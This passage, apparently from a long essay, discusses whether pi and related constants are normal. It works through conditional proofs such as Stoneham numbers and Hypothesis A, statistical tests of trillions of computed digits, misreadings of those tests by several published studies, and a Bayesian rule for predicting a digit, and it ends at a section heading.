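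This argument doesn't work for log 2 because the map for log 2 adds a new fraction at every step and never completes a cycle of doublings with a fixed denominator. Bailey and Crandall think the difficulties "may be insurmountable". The map for α adds amounts that are not ratios of polynomials in n, so the proof doesn't settle any case of Hypothesis A.

The map goes round each cycle three times, so the binary digits of α repeat in the same way. Places 10 to 27 contain 011100 three times in a row, and after place 27 a block of 18 digits appears three times. In *Walking on real numbers*, Aragón Artacho, Bailey and colleagues (2012) noticed this kind of repetition in pictures that draw each base-4 digit as a step north, south, east or west. A million-step walk using the digits of α visits 95,817 different points, while a random walk of that length visits about 200,000. Anyone who knows the pattern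 can predict most of the digits by copying earlier ones. Bailey and Crandall computed the googolth binary digit of α, which is 0, in 2.8 seconds.

### Normal in base 2 but not in base 6

Bailey (2007) proved in *A Non-Normality Result* that the same number α is not normal in base 6. We can see this by multiplying α by 6^(3ᵐ), which moves the point 3ᵐ places to the right in base 6. The first m terms of the series become whole numbers, because 6^(3ᵐ) contains enough 2s and 3s to cancel their denominators. The next term becomes (3/4)^(3ᵐ)/3ᵐ⁺¹, and the later terms are negligible.

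This remainder is so small that its base-6 digits begin with a row of 0s about 16 per cent as long as the stretch of digits before it. For example, 9,487 zeros in a row follow place 59,049. At the end of each such row, the pair 00 makes up at least 13 per cent of all pairs so far. In a normal number, that share would approach 1/36, or under 3 per cent.

Bailey and Borwein (2012), in *Nonnormality of Stoneham constants*, extended this to other bases and other numbers in the family. With 5 in place of 3, the sum of 1/(5ᵏ·2^(5ᵏ)) is normal in base 2 but not in base 10. Its decimals begin 0.00625000119…, and after every place 5ᵐ there is a row of 0s about half as long as the string of decimals before it. The row that begins after place 5¹⁴³, roughly 9 × 10⁹⁹, continues past place 1.3 × 10¹⁰⁰, so the googolth decimal is a 0.

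When Aragón Artacho and colleagues wrote, nobody had proved whether α itself is normal in base 3 or base 5. The online encyclopedia MathWorld lists two manuscripts from September 2026 on numbers of this type. One claims to answer a question of Bailey and Borwein by proving that sums of two such numbers are normal. The OpenAI model GPT-6 Astra reportedly found the proof and wrote a version in Lean, which passed the project's automatic checks. MathWorld reported that no independent review by a specialist was known as of 13 September.

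### How much a conditional proof should raise a credence

If Hypothesis A implies that pi is normal in base 2, a reasoner who has followed the proof must give pi's normality at least as much credence as Hypothesis A. This seldom changes anyone's credences, because pi is only one of infinitely many cases that Hypothesis A covers, so most people who think about it will already be surer that pi is normal than that the whole hypothesis is true.

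Suppose that, before reading the proof, a reasoner gives 99 per cent to pi being normal in base 2, 60 per cent to Hypothesis A, and 0.1 per cent to Hypothesis A being true and pi not being normal. The proof rules out that last combination, so she drops it and scales up her credences in the remaining combinations until they sum to 1. Her credence in normality rises to 0.99/0.999, or about 99.1 per cent. Her credence in Hypothesis A falls to about 59.96 per cent, because the proof rules out one of the cases in which it would be true.

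The proof could be more persuasive to somebody who had strong reasons to believe Hypothesis A but seriously doubted that pi is normal. But it is hard to see what those reasons would be. Bailey and Crandall introduced the hypothesis in the same paper as the conditional proof, and they could not prove it for even one irrational constant. Its main support is that the digits of constants such as log 2 and pi seem to be evenly spread, which is also the usual reason for thinking these constants are normal.

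Because of Hypothesis A, evidence about one constant can be some evidence about another. If the digits of log 2 look evenly spread, that favours the hypothesis, which favours the normality of pi. But someone who already expects all the familiar constants to be normal has taken most of this into account.

For pi alone, the translation adds no evidence. Bailey and Crandall prove that the values of such a map are equidistributed if and only if the matching number is normal. Anyone who has followed their proof must give both statements the same credence.

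The translation may still help someone find a proof. Bailey told Berkeley Lab that it had turned an unapproachable problem into "a more tractable question in the field of chaotic processes". Other prominent mathematicians feared that Hypothesis A might be too hard to prove, and Lagarias thought it "appears intractable".

The conditional proof is even less useful for the decimal digits of pi, because it covers only bases that are powers of two. A number can be normal in all of those bases and still have very long runs of 0s in its decimal expansion, as the sum with powers of 5 does. Nobody expects anything similar of pi, but that confidence comes mainly from the decimals that computers have already produced.

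## Testing the digits already computed

Anyone can download 314 trillion decimals of pi, and since 1949 people have counted the digits of one record after another to see whether they look random. They compare the counts with what a fair ten-sided die would produce. Each throw has a one-in-ten chance of a 7 whatever came before, so we can calculate both the average count and the usual scatter around it. Normality is a weaker assumption that gives no expected counts for comparison, because it fixes only the limits of the digit frequencies, not how close the frequencies should be to those limits after a trillion digits.

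### How to test a count

The tester should choose the stretch of digits, the block length and the test before looking at the digits. A long string has so many features that someone who looks first can always find an unusual one, and testing that feature on the same digits then shows very little.

The next step is to count how often each digit appears. In n throws of the die, a given digit turns up n/10 times on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.09n), which is the typical distance between a count and that average. About two thirds of counts fall within one standard deviation of the average, and about 95 per cent within two.

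Science News reports that the digit 7 occurs 19,999,967,594 times in the first 200 billion decimals of pi, based on the 1999 record computation by Yasumasa Kanada's group. That is 32,406 short of the 20 billion expected if all ten digits were equally likely. The standard deviation is √(0.09 × 200 billion), or 134,164, so the shortfall is 0.24 standard deviations. A fair ten-sided die would miss the expected count by at least that much about 81 per cent of the time. This percentage is the p-value, and only a very small p-value would be evidence that 7 is not as frequent as fair rolls would make it.

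We can test all ten digits together with the chi-squared statistic. For each digit, we square the difference between the observed and expected counts and divide by the expected count, then add up the ten results. For a fair ten-sided die, the total averages 9. It exceeds 16.9 in 5 per cent of cases and falls below 3.3 in another 5 per cent.

Counting pairs of digits also tests whether one digit helps to predict the next, for example whether a 7 is more common after a 3. If we count a pair starting at every digit, the pairs overlap. The pair after a 77 then has a one-in-ten chance of also being 77, so 77s come in clusters and their count varies about 10 per cent more than the count of 37s. Cutting the digits into separate pairs avoids this but halves the number of pairs.

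Long blocks are so rare that a tester can only check whether they appear about as often as expected. Simply Statistics' *How to use Bioconductor to find empirical evidence in support of pi* (2014) finds the block 123456789 twice in the first billion decimals of pi. A billion random digits would contain it about once on average, and between zero and three times in 98 per cent of cases. For single digits, pairs and triples in the same billion decimals, chi-squared tests gave p-values of 0.84, 0.89 and 0.92.

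The last step is to allow for the number of tests, because even if the digits behave as if random, one test in twenty gives a p-value below 0.05 by chance. A simple correction is to divide the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. Someone who tests each of the ten digits separately and accepts a 1 per cent risk overall should ignore any p-value above 0.001. To reach that threshold, a digit's count has to differ from its expected value by about 3.3 standard deviations.

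### The ENIAC study of pi and e

In June 1949 John von Neumann suggested that ENIAC, an early electronic computer, might calculate pi and e to many decimals so that somebody could measure how random the digits were, according to *An ENIAC Determination of π and e* (Reitwiesner, 2004), a reprinted account of the work. The counts appeared the following year in *Statistical Treatment of Values of First 2,000 Decimal Digits of e and of π* (Metropolis, Reitwiesner and von Neumann, 1950). They include the digit before the decimal point, which is 3 for pi. A fair ten-sided die rolled 2,000 times would give each digit about 200 times.

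| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi | 182 | 212 | 207 | 189 | 195 | 205 | 200 | 197 | 202 | 211 |
| e | 196 | 190 | 208 | 202 | 201 | 197 | 204 | 198 | 202 | 202 |

For pi, the squared gaps add up to 822. Dividing by 200 gives a chi-squared statistic of 4.11, and about one random string in ten would be at least that even. For e, they add up to only 222, which gives a statistic of 1.11, and fewer than one random string in a thousand would be that even. The counts for e typically miss 200 by less than 5, compared with about 13 for a die.

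The evenness in the digits of e appeared suddenly. At 1,500 digits the statistic was 3.69, which is low but not alarming, and most of the final drop came between 1,900 and 2,000 digits. Metropolis and colleagues thought something near that point might interest number theorists, so the ENIAC team calculated another 500 digits for them. At 2,500 digits the statistic was 1.90, and a value that low or lower would occur in about seven of every thousand random strings. Metropolis and colleagues took this as a sign that the digits of e were not random.

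But the count at 2,500 digits includes the first 2,000, whose evenness had prompted the extra work. The 500 new digits look ordinary on their own. They raised the sum of the squared gaps by 253, from 222 to 475. Adding 500 throws of a fair ten-sided die to the same starting counts would raise it by about 450 on average, with a standard deviation of about 300.

People kept testing the digits of pi as more were computed. *Pseudo random generator based on irrational numbers* lists a test by Pathria in 1962 on 10,000 decimals and one by Esmenjaud-Bonnardel in 1965 on 100,000, neither of which found a problem.

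### Trueb's count of 22.4 trillion decimals

In 2016 Peter Trueb computed 22,459,157,718,361 decimals of pi, a total he chose to match π^e trillion. In *Digit Statistics of the First π^e Trillion Decimal Digits of π* (2016), he counted how often each block of one, two and three digits appears in those decimals and in the 18.7 trillion hexadecimal digits from the same computation. All 1,110 decimal frequencies and 4,368 hexadecimal frequencies were within four standard deviations of their expected values.

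If the digits came from a fair die, about fifteen of the 5,478 frequencies would fall more than three standard deviations from their expected values, so a few deviations of that size would not have been concerning. There would also be about a 30% chance of at least one falling more than four standard deviations away. Trueb's result is therefore what we would expect from a fair die, and the frequencies are not suspiciously even.

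Trueb also checked the spread of each group of frequencies. For single decimal digits, the variance (the average squared difference from the expected frequency) was 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵, compared with the 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ expected from a die. Roba and Podnieks (2025), in *Digits of pi*, point out that this is 25 per cent too high and ask whether it should count as confirmation. But a variance calculated from only ten frequencies is very uncertain. Trueb gives its standard deviation as 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the excess is about half a standard deviation. The largest discrepancy among his six groups was 1.33 standard deviations, for decimal triples.

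### Using the digits of pi to estimate pi

Razeto and Rossi ran a different kind of test on all 314 trillion decimals. They treated the digits as random numbers and used them in a standard method of estimating pi. The method places random points in a square with sides of length 1, which contains a quarter circle of radius 1 centered on one corner. The quarter circle covers π/4 of the square, so four times the share of points that land inside it is an estimate of pi.

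They made each point from consecutive digits, using one group for the horizontal coordinate and the next for the vertical. They describe the run as using 16 digits per point, eight for each coordinate, but their totals imply 14, as in their plan. They report 22,428,557,114,832 points, which would use up almost exactly 314 trillion digits at 14 per point but would have needed 359 trillion at 16.

Of these points, 17,615,350,257,158 fell inside the curve, which gives an estimate for pi of 3.14159313, with a standard error of 0.00000035. The estimate is too high by 0.00000048, or about 1.4 standard errors, and random points would miss by at least that much 17 per cent of the time. They calculated this p-value in two ways, from the pooled count and from the scatter among 628 separate estimates, one for each file of digits. Both calculations use the same points, so their agreement isn't a second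 confirmation. The method is a poor way to calculate pi, since the fraction 355/113 is closer to pi than this estimate.

The method is also a fairly insensitive test of the digits. If 7s were slightly too common throughout, points would shift a little to the right and upwards, and fewer would land inside the curve. But the last few digits of each coordinate hardly affect where a point falls, so most of the digits contribute almost nothing. The bias would have to be about fifteen times as large to stand out in this estimate as in a plain count of 7s in the same data.

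In their other, more thorough check, they counted how often each seven-digit number from 0000000 to 9999999 occurred among the coordinates in each file. A file of 500 billion digits contains about 71 billion such numbers, so each should occur roughly 7,143 times, give or take 85. They ran a chi-squared test on each file and found that the 628 p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for random digits. Looking at all the p-values together also accounts for multiple testing, because about six of the 628 should fall below 0.01 by chance.

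### How far people have tested e and the square root of 2

People have tested e and √2 much less than pi. Simon Plouffe searched for patterns in the first trillion decimals of pi and the first billion of ten other constants, including e and √2. According to Roba and Podnieks, who quote his 2022 report, he found none. This result covers only the patterns his program was written to find. Plouffe thought only Google could run such tests on the 100 trillion decimals of pi known by then. Four years later, Razeto and Rossi tested 314 trillion in about ten days with 32 processor cores, though their tests were simpler.

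Roba and Podnieks also stopped at a billion digits for e and √2. They tracked the running total of the digits, which should average 4.5. For √2, the total was about 0.4 to 1.5 standard deviations below its expected value nearly all the way from 100 million to a billion digits. A deviation of that size is unremarkable at any one point, but they take the fact that the total stayed low for so long as evidence against randomness.

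Plenty of digits have been computed, but too few tests have been run on them. Numberworld, the website of Yee's y-cruncher program, lists a computation of a trillion digits of e from July 2010, and the records for both pi and e are now much higher. The program can also count how often each digit appears as part of a record run. Numberworld's *Benchmark Validation File* (2024), from a computation of the square root of 3, gives the count of each digit in 3.14 trillion decimals. The chi-squared statistic for those ten counts is 5.9, which is quite ordinary.

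With a billion digits, the standard deviation of a digit's frequency is about one in 100,000, which is 150 times as large as with Trueb's trillions of digits. This is still far too small to matter to someone pricing a bet on one digit.

### The smallest bias a test can reveal

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a bias of a given size. For 22.4 trillion digits, the standard deviation of a digit's frequency is √(0.09/n), or about 6.3 in 100 million. Suppose the digits came from a loaded ten-sided die that landed on 7 with probability 0.1000003. A test using the earlier threshold of 3.3 standard deviations would detect this bias more than nine times in ten. The bias would raise the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7 by only 0.00003 cents.

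Halving the smallest detectable bias takes four times as many digits, so extending the test from Trueb's data to all 314 trillion digits reduces the standard deviation only to about 1.7 in 100 million.

These figures apply to a bias that affects every place equally. If 7 were favoured only at every thousandth place, the effect on the overall count would be a thousand times smaller, and the chance of a 7 at those places would have to reach about 0.1003 to be detectable. A tester who knew which places to examine could count them separately and detect a chance of about 0.10001. If 7 were slightly too common at odd-numbered places and too rare by the same amount at even-numbered ones, an overall count of 7s would not show the bias, however many digits were counted.

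The same goes for links between distant digits. Razeto and Rossi's blocks of seven would reveal a tendency for a digit to repeat three places later, since both digits often fall in the same block, but would miss a tendency to repeat a thousand places later. Someone has to think of each such pattern and test for it.

### The longest blocks

Longer blocks each occur less often, and a chi-squared test becomes unreliable when the expected count of each block falls below about five. Trueb's digits would be enough to test blocks of up to 12 digits, each of which should occur about 22 times. All 314 trillion digits would be enough for blocks of 13, with about 31 occurrences each. Testing 13-digit blocks would need ten trillion counters, which explains why people stop at much shorter blocks.

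Testers can check longer blocks by looking for repeats instead of counting every block. According to Science News, the statistician Ted Jaditz extended the analysis of pi's digits to clusters of up to 16 digits in 2000 and found nothing significant. There are ten quadrillion possible 16-digit blocks, so nearly all of them were missing from the digits then known. But 200 billion random digits should contain about two million pairs of matching 16-digit blocks, and a tester can compare that number with the number found in pi. In 314 trillion random digits, about fifty pairs of 27-digit blocks should match. Counting repeats can't test blocks much longer than that with the digits now available.

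Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2012), in *Normality and the Digits of π*, used a far more cautious limit. They tested 15.9 trillion binary digits of pi and applied a rule that lets the block length grow only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of digits. This allowed blocks of up to five bits, and six would have required more than 18 quintillion bits. Their tolerance was very generous. The count of 1s could have been 13 standard deviations out and still passed. In fact it was off by about 0.6, and the worst of the 32 five-bit blocks by about 2.6, so the digits would have passed an ordinary test too. (They go on to argue from these counts that pi is almost certainly normal, which takes a further assumption.)

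Sevcik (2018), in *Fractal analysis of Pi normality*, objected that frequency tests usually cover blocks of fewer than five digits and could miss more complex structure, so he examined the sequence as a whole. He plotted the first billion decimals as a jagged line, scaled it to fit a square, and calculated a fractal dimension from its length. This dimension is 1 for a smooth curve and 2 for a line that fills the square. It rose from 1.23 for ten digits to 1.888421 for a billion, and he took the approach towards 2 as a sign of randomness.

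This test checks less than its description suggests, because with so many digits the length of the line depends almost entirely on the average gap between neighbouring digits. For a fair ten-sided die that gap is 3.3, and putting 3.3 into Sevcik's formula gives 1.888422 for a billion digits, practically the value he found. His figure therefore confirms that neighbouring digits of pi differ by the expected amount on average, which a count of pairs would also have shown. Any other sequence with the same average gap would get the same score, including one with an obvious pattern.

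### Why no prefix can settle normality

Any finite string of digits can begin either a normal number or one that is not normal. For example, the 314 trillion known decimals of pi form a normal number if they are followed by the digits of Champernowne's number, but if they are followed by endless 0s they form a fraction, which is not normal in any base. Both numbers pass every test in this section that uses decimals of pi, with the same scores as pi.

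Failing a test doesn't refute normality either. The surplus of 1s in the first million digits of Champernowne's number amounts to 266 standard deviations. A tester would rightly reject the die model, but the number is normal. Trueb correctly calls his counts consistent with pi being normal in bases 10 and 16, but strictly speaking any other counts would also have been consistent with it.

A test can reject only a specific account of how the digits in the prefix behave. Trueb's counts are very hard to reconcile with a die on which 7 has a chance of 0.100001, because such a die would usually produce a frequency of 7s about 16 standard deviations above one tenth. The counts are much weaker evidence against a rule that leaves most digits unchanged. Putting a 7 at every decimal position that is a power of ten, as in the doctored number from earlier, would change at most 14 of the first 314 trillion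 decimals of pi. This would barely change the scores on any of these tests, but it would guarantee that the googolth digit is a 7.

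## Mistakes in reading the tests

Counts of single digits, pairs and triples in pi all look like those from rolls of a fair ten-sided die, yet a few papers have reported that the digits of pi and other constants are not random. The calculations behind these reports are mostly correct, but the conclusions don't follow from them. People make similar mistakes in reasoning when the digits pass a test.

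### The running totals of twelve constants

Roba and Podnieks kept a running total of the digits of each of twelve constants, over the first billion decimals of each and the first ten billion of pi. After n digits, the total should be about 4.5n. For a fair ten-sided die numbered 0 to 9, the standard deviation of this total is √(8.25n), or about 91,000 after a billion throws. The deviation here is the gap between the total and 4.5n, divided by this standard deviation.

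Roba and Podnieks compared the deviations with two laws about dice. The central limit theorem is about many sequences of the same length. If we throw a die a million times, note the deviation, and repeat this many times, the deviations will follow the bell curve. About 68 per cent will lie between −1 and 1, and about 16 per cent above 1. Roba and Podnieks calculate that, for sequences of at least a million throws, the share below any given value differs from the bell curve's by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

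The law of the iterated logarithm applies to one endless sequence and compares the deviation after n throws with √(2 log log n). With probability 1, the ratio of the two comes as close as we like to both 1 and −1 infinitely often, but it exceeds any given number above 1, such as 1.01, only finitely many times. The value of √(2 log log n) is 2.46 after a billion throws, 2.50 after ten billion, and only about 3.3 after a googol.

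Roba and Podnieks argue that if the digits of constants behave like independent throws, their totals should follow these laws. For seven of the twelve constants, including pi and the square roots of 2 and 3, the deviation tended to stay on one side of zero. For the other five, including e and the golden ratio, it crossed zero repeatedly. But the deviation for e was below 0.6 at almost every place up to a billion, whereas 16 per cent of values on the bell curve are above 1. They conclude that none of the twelve constants produced its first billion digits in a "truly random" way, and that there is little point in examining many more.

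Some of their cautions are right. They stress that the digits are fixed, that no finite stretch of digits can confirm either law because both concern limits, and that their two kinds of graph contain essentially the same information and so don't count as two findings. They also report the failure of a conjecture from the 2014 version of the paper, that the ratio in the second law tends to zero. The first ten million digits of pi, e and √2 seemed to support it, but it broke down soon afterwards for most of the twelve constants.

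### How long a fair walk stays on one side

The total of a fair die's throws, measured from its expected value, is a random walk. Most people expect such a walk to spend about half its time above zero and half below. Paul Lévy showed in 1939 that this is the least likely outcome. According to his arcsine law, the share of time that a long walk spends above zero is at most x with probability

(2/π) × arcsin(√x).

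The walk has a 20.5 per cent probability of spending at most a tenth of its time above zero, and the same probability of spending at most a tenth below. It therefore has a 41 per cent probability of spending at least 90 per cent of its time on one side. The probability of a split between 40–60 and 60–40 is only 13 per cent.

This is because a walk has no tendency to return to zero. After 100 million throws, the total is typically some 29,000 away from its expected value, and the next throws are as likely to widen the gap as to narrow it. Undoing that gap usually takes at least another 100 million throws. The chance that the walk never crosses zero between the 100-millionth throw and the billionth is also 20.5 per cent.

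Among twelve fair walks, we should therefore expect about five to spend at least 90 per cent of their time on one side, and there is about an 18 per cent chance that seven or more will. Roba and Podnieks don't claim that all seven of their constants reached 90 per cent. If the standard is 80 per cent, the expected number is just over seven, so by either standard we should expect a die to produce one-sided curves too.

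### Why the histogram need not be a bell curve

Roba and Podnieks also argue that 16 per cent of the running totals should lie more than one standard deviation above 4.5n. This misapplies the central limit theorem, which gives 16 per cent as a share of many separate sequences, all stopped at the same n. Roba and Podnieks use it as a share of the places in a single sequence. The totals at those places are not independent, because the total at place 900 million includes the total at place 450 million, and the correlation between those two deviations is 0.71.

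In 1988, Gunnar Brosamler and Peter Schatte independently proved a theorem about the histogram of a single sequence. It gives place n a weight of 1/n. If we add up the weights of all the places where the deviation lies below some value and divide by the total weight, the result approaches the bell curve's share below that value with probability 1. Without the weights, the share of places where the deviation is above zero does not converge. With probability 1, it keeps moving between values close to 0 and values close to 1.

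In an unweighted histogram of a billion places, 90 per cent of the entries come from places between 100 million and a billion. Weighting the nth place by 1/n gives every tenfold range the same influence. The histogram would still be ragged, because a billion digits contain only nine such ranges and the deviation changes slowly from one to the next. For estimating an average deviation, the weighted histogram provides about as much information as five independent observations.

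A much better test would cut the same billion digits into a thousand stretches of a million digits and find the deviation of each stretch separately. For a fair die these deviations are independent, so their plain histogram should follow the bell curve, with about 160 of them above 1.

Roba and Podnieks report that the deviation for √2 stayed between −1.48 and −0.36 from 100 million digits to a billion, which is less ordinary than anything else in their graphs. Deviations often stay below zero for that long, but an estimate from the theory of Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, puts the chance of staying inside some band that narrow at two or three in a thousand. With twelve constants, the chance that at least one does it is about 3 per cent, before any allowance for noticing the band only after drawing the graph. For pi they report an even narrower band from 1.9 billion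 digits to ten billion, which has a chance of about one in a thousand, though the starting point also came from the graph. Anyone who suspects that these curves are too steady could fix a band in advance and test it on later digits, since trillions are available for both constants.

Roba and Podnieks saw no sign that pi's curve would change, but digit counts from the record by Yasumasa Kanada's group, public since 1999, show that it did. The first 200 billion decimals add up to about 118,000 less than the expected 900 billion, a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. The curve had therefore left its band and crossed zero somewhere between ten billion and 200 billion digits.

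### The variance in Trueb's count

Roba and Podnieks also ask whether Trueb's digit frequencies, whose variance was 25 per cent higher than expected, confirm that the digits are equally frequent. The excess is only about half a standard deviation, and it looks just as ordinary as a chi-squared statistic.

The chi-squared statistic is 10n times the sum of the squared gaps between each digit's frequency and one tenth, where n is the number of digits counted. If Trueb's variance of 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ is that sum divided by ten, the statistic is 11.2. If he divided by nine, it is 10.1. Random digits would give a value of at least 11.2 about 26 per cent of the time, and at least 10.1 about 34 per cent of the time. The largest single gap, about 1.9 standard deviations, is not unusual either, because at least one of the ten frequencies would be that far from one tenth nearly half the time.

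No count could confirm that the digits' limiting frequencies are equal, but this one gives no reason to doubt that they are.

### Ganz's 222 blocks

Reinhard Ganz published *The Decimal Expansion of π Is Not Statistically Random* in 2014. The result was striking enough that colleagues asked several mathematicians for their opinion, and four of them repeated the work. In *Reproducibility in Computational Science*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2016) describe Ganz's test and their attempt to repeat it.

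Ganz cut the first ten trillion decimals of pi into 222 blocks of 45 billion digits. He divided each block into five billion groups of nine digits and counted the groups with at least five identical digits in a row, such as 157777704. If the digits are random, a group has such a run with probability 0.00046. (The run starts at the first digit with probability 1/10,000, and at each of the next four with probability 0.9/10,000.) A block should therefore contain 2.3 million of these groups on average. Ganz marked a block 1 if it had more than 2.3 million and 0 if it did not.

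If the digits are random, the 222 marks should look like tosses of a fair coin. Ganz then listed the lengths of the runs of equal marks, so that 00100011 would give 2, 1, 3, 2. He subtracted each run length from a neighbour's and, in a second version, from the length of a run half the list away. These differences should be spread symmetrically around zero. His standardised measures of the departure from symmetry were 3.93 and 3.50, which both exceeded the threshold of 3.49 he had set for a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand.

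Each step of the procedure follows from the one before, so a genuine failure at the end would be evidence against the digits being random. But the procedure discards nearly all of the data, reducing ten trillion digits to 222 marks and those marks to 54 differences.

Bailey and colleagues obtained the same two numbers as Ganz. They then ran his test on the same digits with nine other block counts, from 213 to 258, and none led to a rejection. A lasting tendency in how often digits repeat should not vanish when the number of blocks changes from 222 to 217 or 226. Each extra run took about 100 hours on two processors, and Bailey and colleagues wonder why Ganz didn't try other block counts himself.

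It isn't clear from the reruns how the number 222 arose. Bailey and colleagues mention cherry-picking and, "more charitably, a lucky fluke". Ten independent tries at a rate of one in a thousand would produce a false alarm only about 1 per cent of the time, so choosing among these ten block counts doesn't fully explain Ganz's result. But he could also have used groups of another length, a different pattern within them, or another comparison between runs, and each option adds to the number of tests somebody could have reported. He gave no reason for his version that wouldn't apply equally to the nine that found nothing. Bailey and colleagues conclude that his evidence is unconvincing, which is a narrower claim than saying that pi's digits are random.

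In *Further Evidence for Randomness in π*, Skiena followed up on anomalies reported in other experiments on the digits by running a larger set of experiments, and found no significant sign of non-randomness.

### Grading pi against random number generators

In the third case, the physicists Shu-Ju Tu and Ephraim Fischbach wrote in *A study on the randomness of the digits of pi* (2005) that the digits are good candidates for a random number generator. They did not claim that the digits were not random. Purdue News added "but not always the best" to its headline, *Pi seems a good random number generator* (2005). The Christian Science Monitor then reported in *Humble Pi* that pi might not be as random as people had believed.

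Tu and Fischbach split roughly the first 100 million digits into groups of ten and read each group as a number between 0 and 1, so that 1415926535 became 0.1415926535. They used sets of three numbers as the coordinates of points in a cube, then measured the points' distances from the centre and the angles formed by the lines between them. They repeated some of this work in six dimensions. They also ran the same tests on 30 software random number generators and one physical device that relied on turbulence in a fluid. They gave each source a letter grade based on how many standard deviations its result lay from the expected value.

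Pi never scored below a B, and in one test it did better than all 31 other sources. In most tests, at least one other source did better than pi. This would be expected even if all 32 sources were equally random, though Purdue News presents it as a surprise. Each source would have one chance in 32 of landing closest to the expected value, so at least one other source would do better than pi in about 97 per cent of tests.

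The grades also wrongly favor results close to the expected value. A random source should typically miss that value by about one standard deviation, and one that earned the top grade every time would be suspiciously even, as the early counts for e were. A single miss of two standard deviations is also a poor reason to mark a source down, because a good source misses by at least that much about once in twenty tests.

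The statistician George Marsaglia, who wrote the widely used Diehard randomness tests, replied in January 2006. According to the abstract in Netlib's bibliography, he showed that the whole procedure amounts to calculating the average of (U₂ − U₁)(U₂ − U₃), where the Us are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The expected average is 1/12, since U₂² averages 1/3 and each product of two different Us averages 1/4. Marsaglia calculated this average for the first 960 million digits of pi and also ran a harder test, on how the individual values were distributed. Pi did as well as other generators on both. He wrote that the letter grades suggested "naivety in the extreme". A bibliography of pi at the University of Utah lists the Purdue paper with a note that its statistical analysis is flawed.

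Fischbach had told Purdue News that the results did not imply any pattern in pi and were probably more informative about the generators, some of which had failed outright. The study therefore did not support the newspaper's reading. But the grades made the mistake easy to make, because they turned ordinary chance variation into a ranking.

### Treating a passed test as proof

It is just as wrong to conclude from good results that pi is normal. Sevcik warned that "infinity is far away" but still concluded that his fractal analysis of a billion digits "indicates that π is normal in base 10". Razeto and Rossi are more careful about their 314 trillion digits, stating that their estimate of pi neither proves normality nor establishes that the digits are independent. They also write that no detectable statistical bias emerges at that scale, but this can only refer to the tests they ran.

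In an earlier paper, from October 2005, Marsaglia adapted the Diehard tests to decimal digits and applied them to the first billion digits of pi, e and √2. All three did very well, apart from one questionable result for √2 in a test of five-digit "words", which isn't alarming among so many tests. But he also found that the decimals of most fractions k/p, where p is a large prime, pass the same tests. No fraction is normal in any base, so passing these tests doesn't show that a number is normal.

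Such a fraction can look random for an extremely long time. If p has 400 digits, the decimals can run for nearly 10⁴⁰⁰ places before they repeat. Yet anyone who knows k and p can find the googolth decimal with fewer than 700 multiplications, using the same remainder trick as the Bailey–Borwein–Plouffe formula. Someone who knows only the first thousand decimals can recover the fraction and do the same. Anyone who gave that digit a probability of one in ten because the fraction passed every Diehard test would have been guessing at a digit they could easily have computed.

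Normality itself is also a weaker property than people tend to assume when they describe digits as random. Champernowne's number is normal although its first million digits contain far too many 1s. In 2013 Adrian Belshaw and Peter Borwein proposed a stricter criterion, strong normality, that takes account of the size of such gaps. It applies the law of the iterated logarithm to each digit's count instead of the digit total. In base 10, the excess of 7s among the first n digits, divided by

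√(2 × 0.09n × log log n),

must come as close as we like to 1 infinitely often and to −1 infinitely often, without going beyond 1.01 or −1.01, or any other wider limits, more than finitely many times. The other nine digits must meet the same condition, and so must separate blocks of every length, with 0.09 replaced by the corresponding variance. Almost all numbers are strongly normal.

Champernowne's number is not strongly normal. Its first million digits include 79,810 more 1s than an even share, which is about 116 times the square root above (about 687). This ratio grows without limit. By the time the number has listed every d-digit number that begins with a 1, those leading digits alone have added an excess of 0.9 × 10ᵈ⁻¹ ones, and fewer than 2d × 10ᵈ⁻¹ digits have gone by. The excess is then more than 0.45/d of all the digits so far, while the square root, as a share of those digits,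 shrinks much faster than 1/d.

A number can also be normal but too orderly to meet a stronger condition of statistical randomness. Bailey and colleagues mention one example, Stoneham's constant (the number α from earlier). It is provably normal in base 2, but its binary digits contain longer and longer blocks that each appear three times in a row.

Strong normality comes closer to what people mean by random digits, but it is still a statement about limits, so no prefix can establish it. It also doesn't determine any particular digit. If we change a strongly normal number as before, putting 7s at decimal places 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, we change at most log₁₀ n of the first n digits. That is negligible next to √n, so the number is still strongly normal, and the digit at its googolth decimal place is 7.

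## Turning digit counts into a probability

A statistical test on the digits of pi assesses a hypothesis, but someone pricing a bet on the googolth digit needs a probability. Bayesian statistics can produce one from the digit counts. It starts by assigning probabilities to the possible frequencies of each digit, revises those probabilities using the counts, and then averages the frequencies, weighted by the revised probabilities.

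### The flat prior and its prediction rule

Suppose the digits behave like throws of a ten-sided die that may be loaded. Let θ₀ be the unknown chance of a 0, θ₁ the chance of a 1, and so on up to θ₉. The ten chances add up to 1. A reasoner who knows nothing about the loading can give every possible set of ten chances the same weight before looking at any digits. Statisticians call this weighting a flat Dirichlet prior, after a family of distributions over such sets.

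If we knew the ten chances, a particular string with n₀ 0s, n₁ 1s and so on would have probability θ₀ⁿ⁰ × θ₁ⁿ¹ × … × θ₉ⁿ⁹. The average of this over all possible sets of chances is

9! × n₀! × n₁! × … × n₉!/(n + 9)!,

where n is the total number of digits. To find the probability that the next digit is a 7, we work out the same average for the string with a 7 added and divide it by the average for the original string. The 7s contribute (n₇ + 1)! instead of n₇!, the denominator becomes (n + 10)!, and everything else cancels. This leaves

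(n₇ + 1)/(n + 10).

With no digits counted, the rule gives each digit a probability of one tenth. If the first digit seen is a 7, the probability that the next is also a 7 rises to 2/11, or about 18 per cent. Science News reported 19,999,967,594 7s in the first 200 billion decimals of pi, and with that count the rule gives a 7 a probability of 0.099999838. This is less than two ten-millionths below one tenth, and it lowers the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 on a 7 by 0.000016 cents.

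The flat prior is the same for all ten digits, so the credence in each was one tenth before anyone counted. Counting 200 billion digits scarcely changes that credence, but makes it much less sensitive to each new digit. One extra 7 raises the credence in 7 by eight percentage points at the start, but by only about five parts in a trillion after 200 billion digits.

The rule uses only the counts and ignores the order of the digits, so it gives the same probabilities for the digit right after the counted ones and for the googolth digit. Treating them alike is a strong assumption about digits nobody has computed.

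### Equal frequencies against unequal ones

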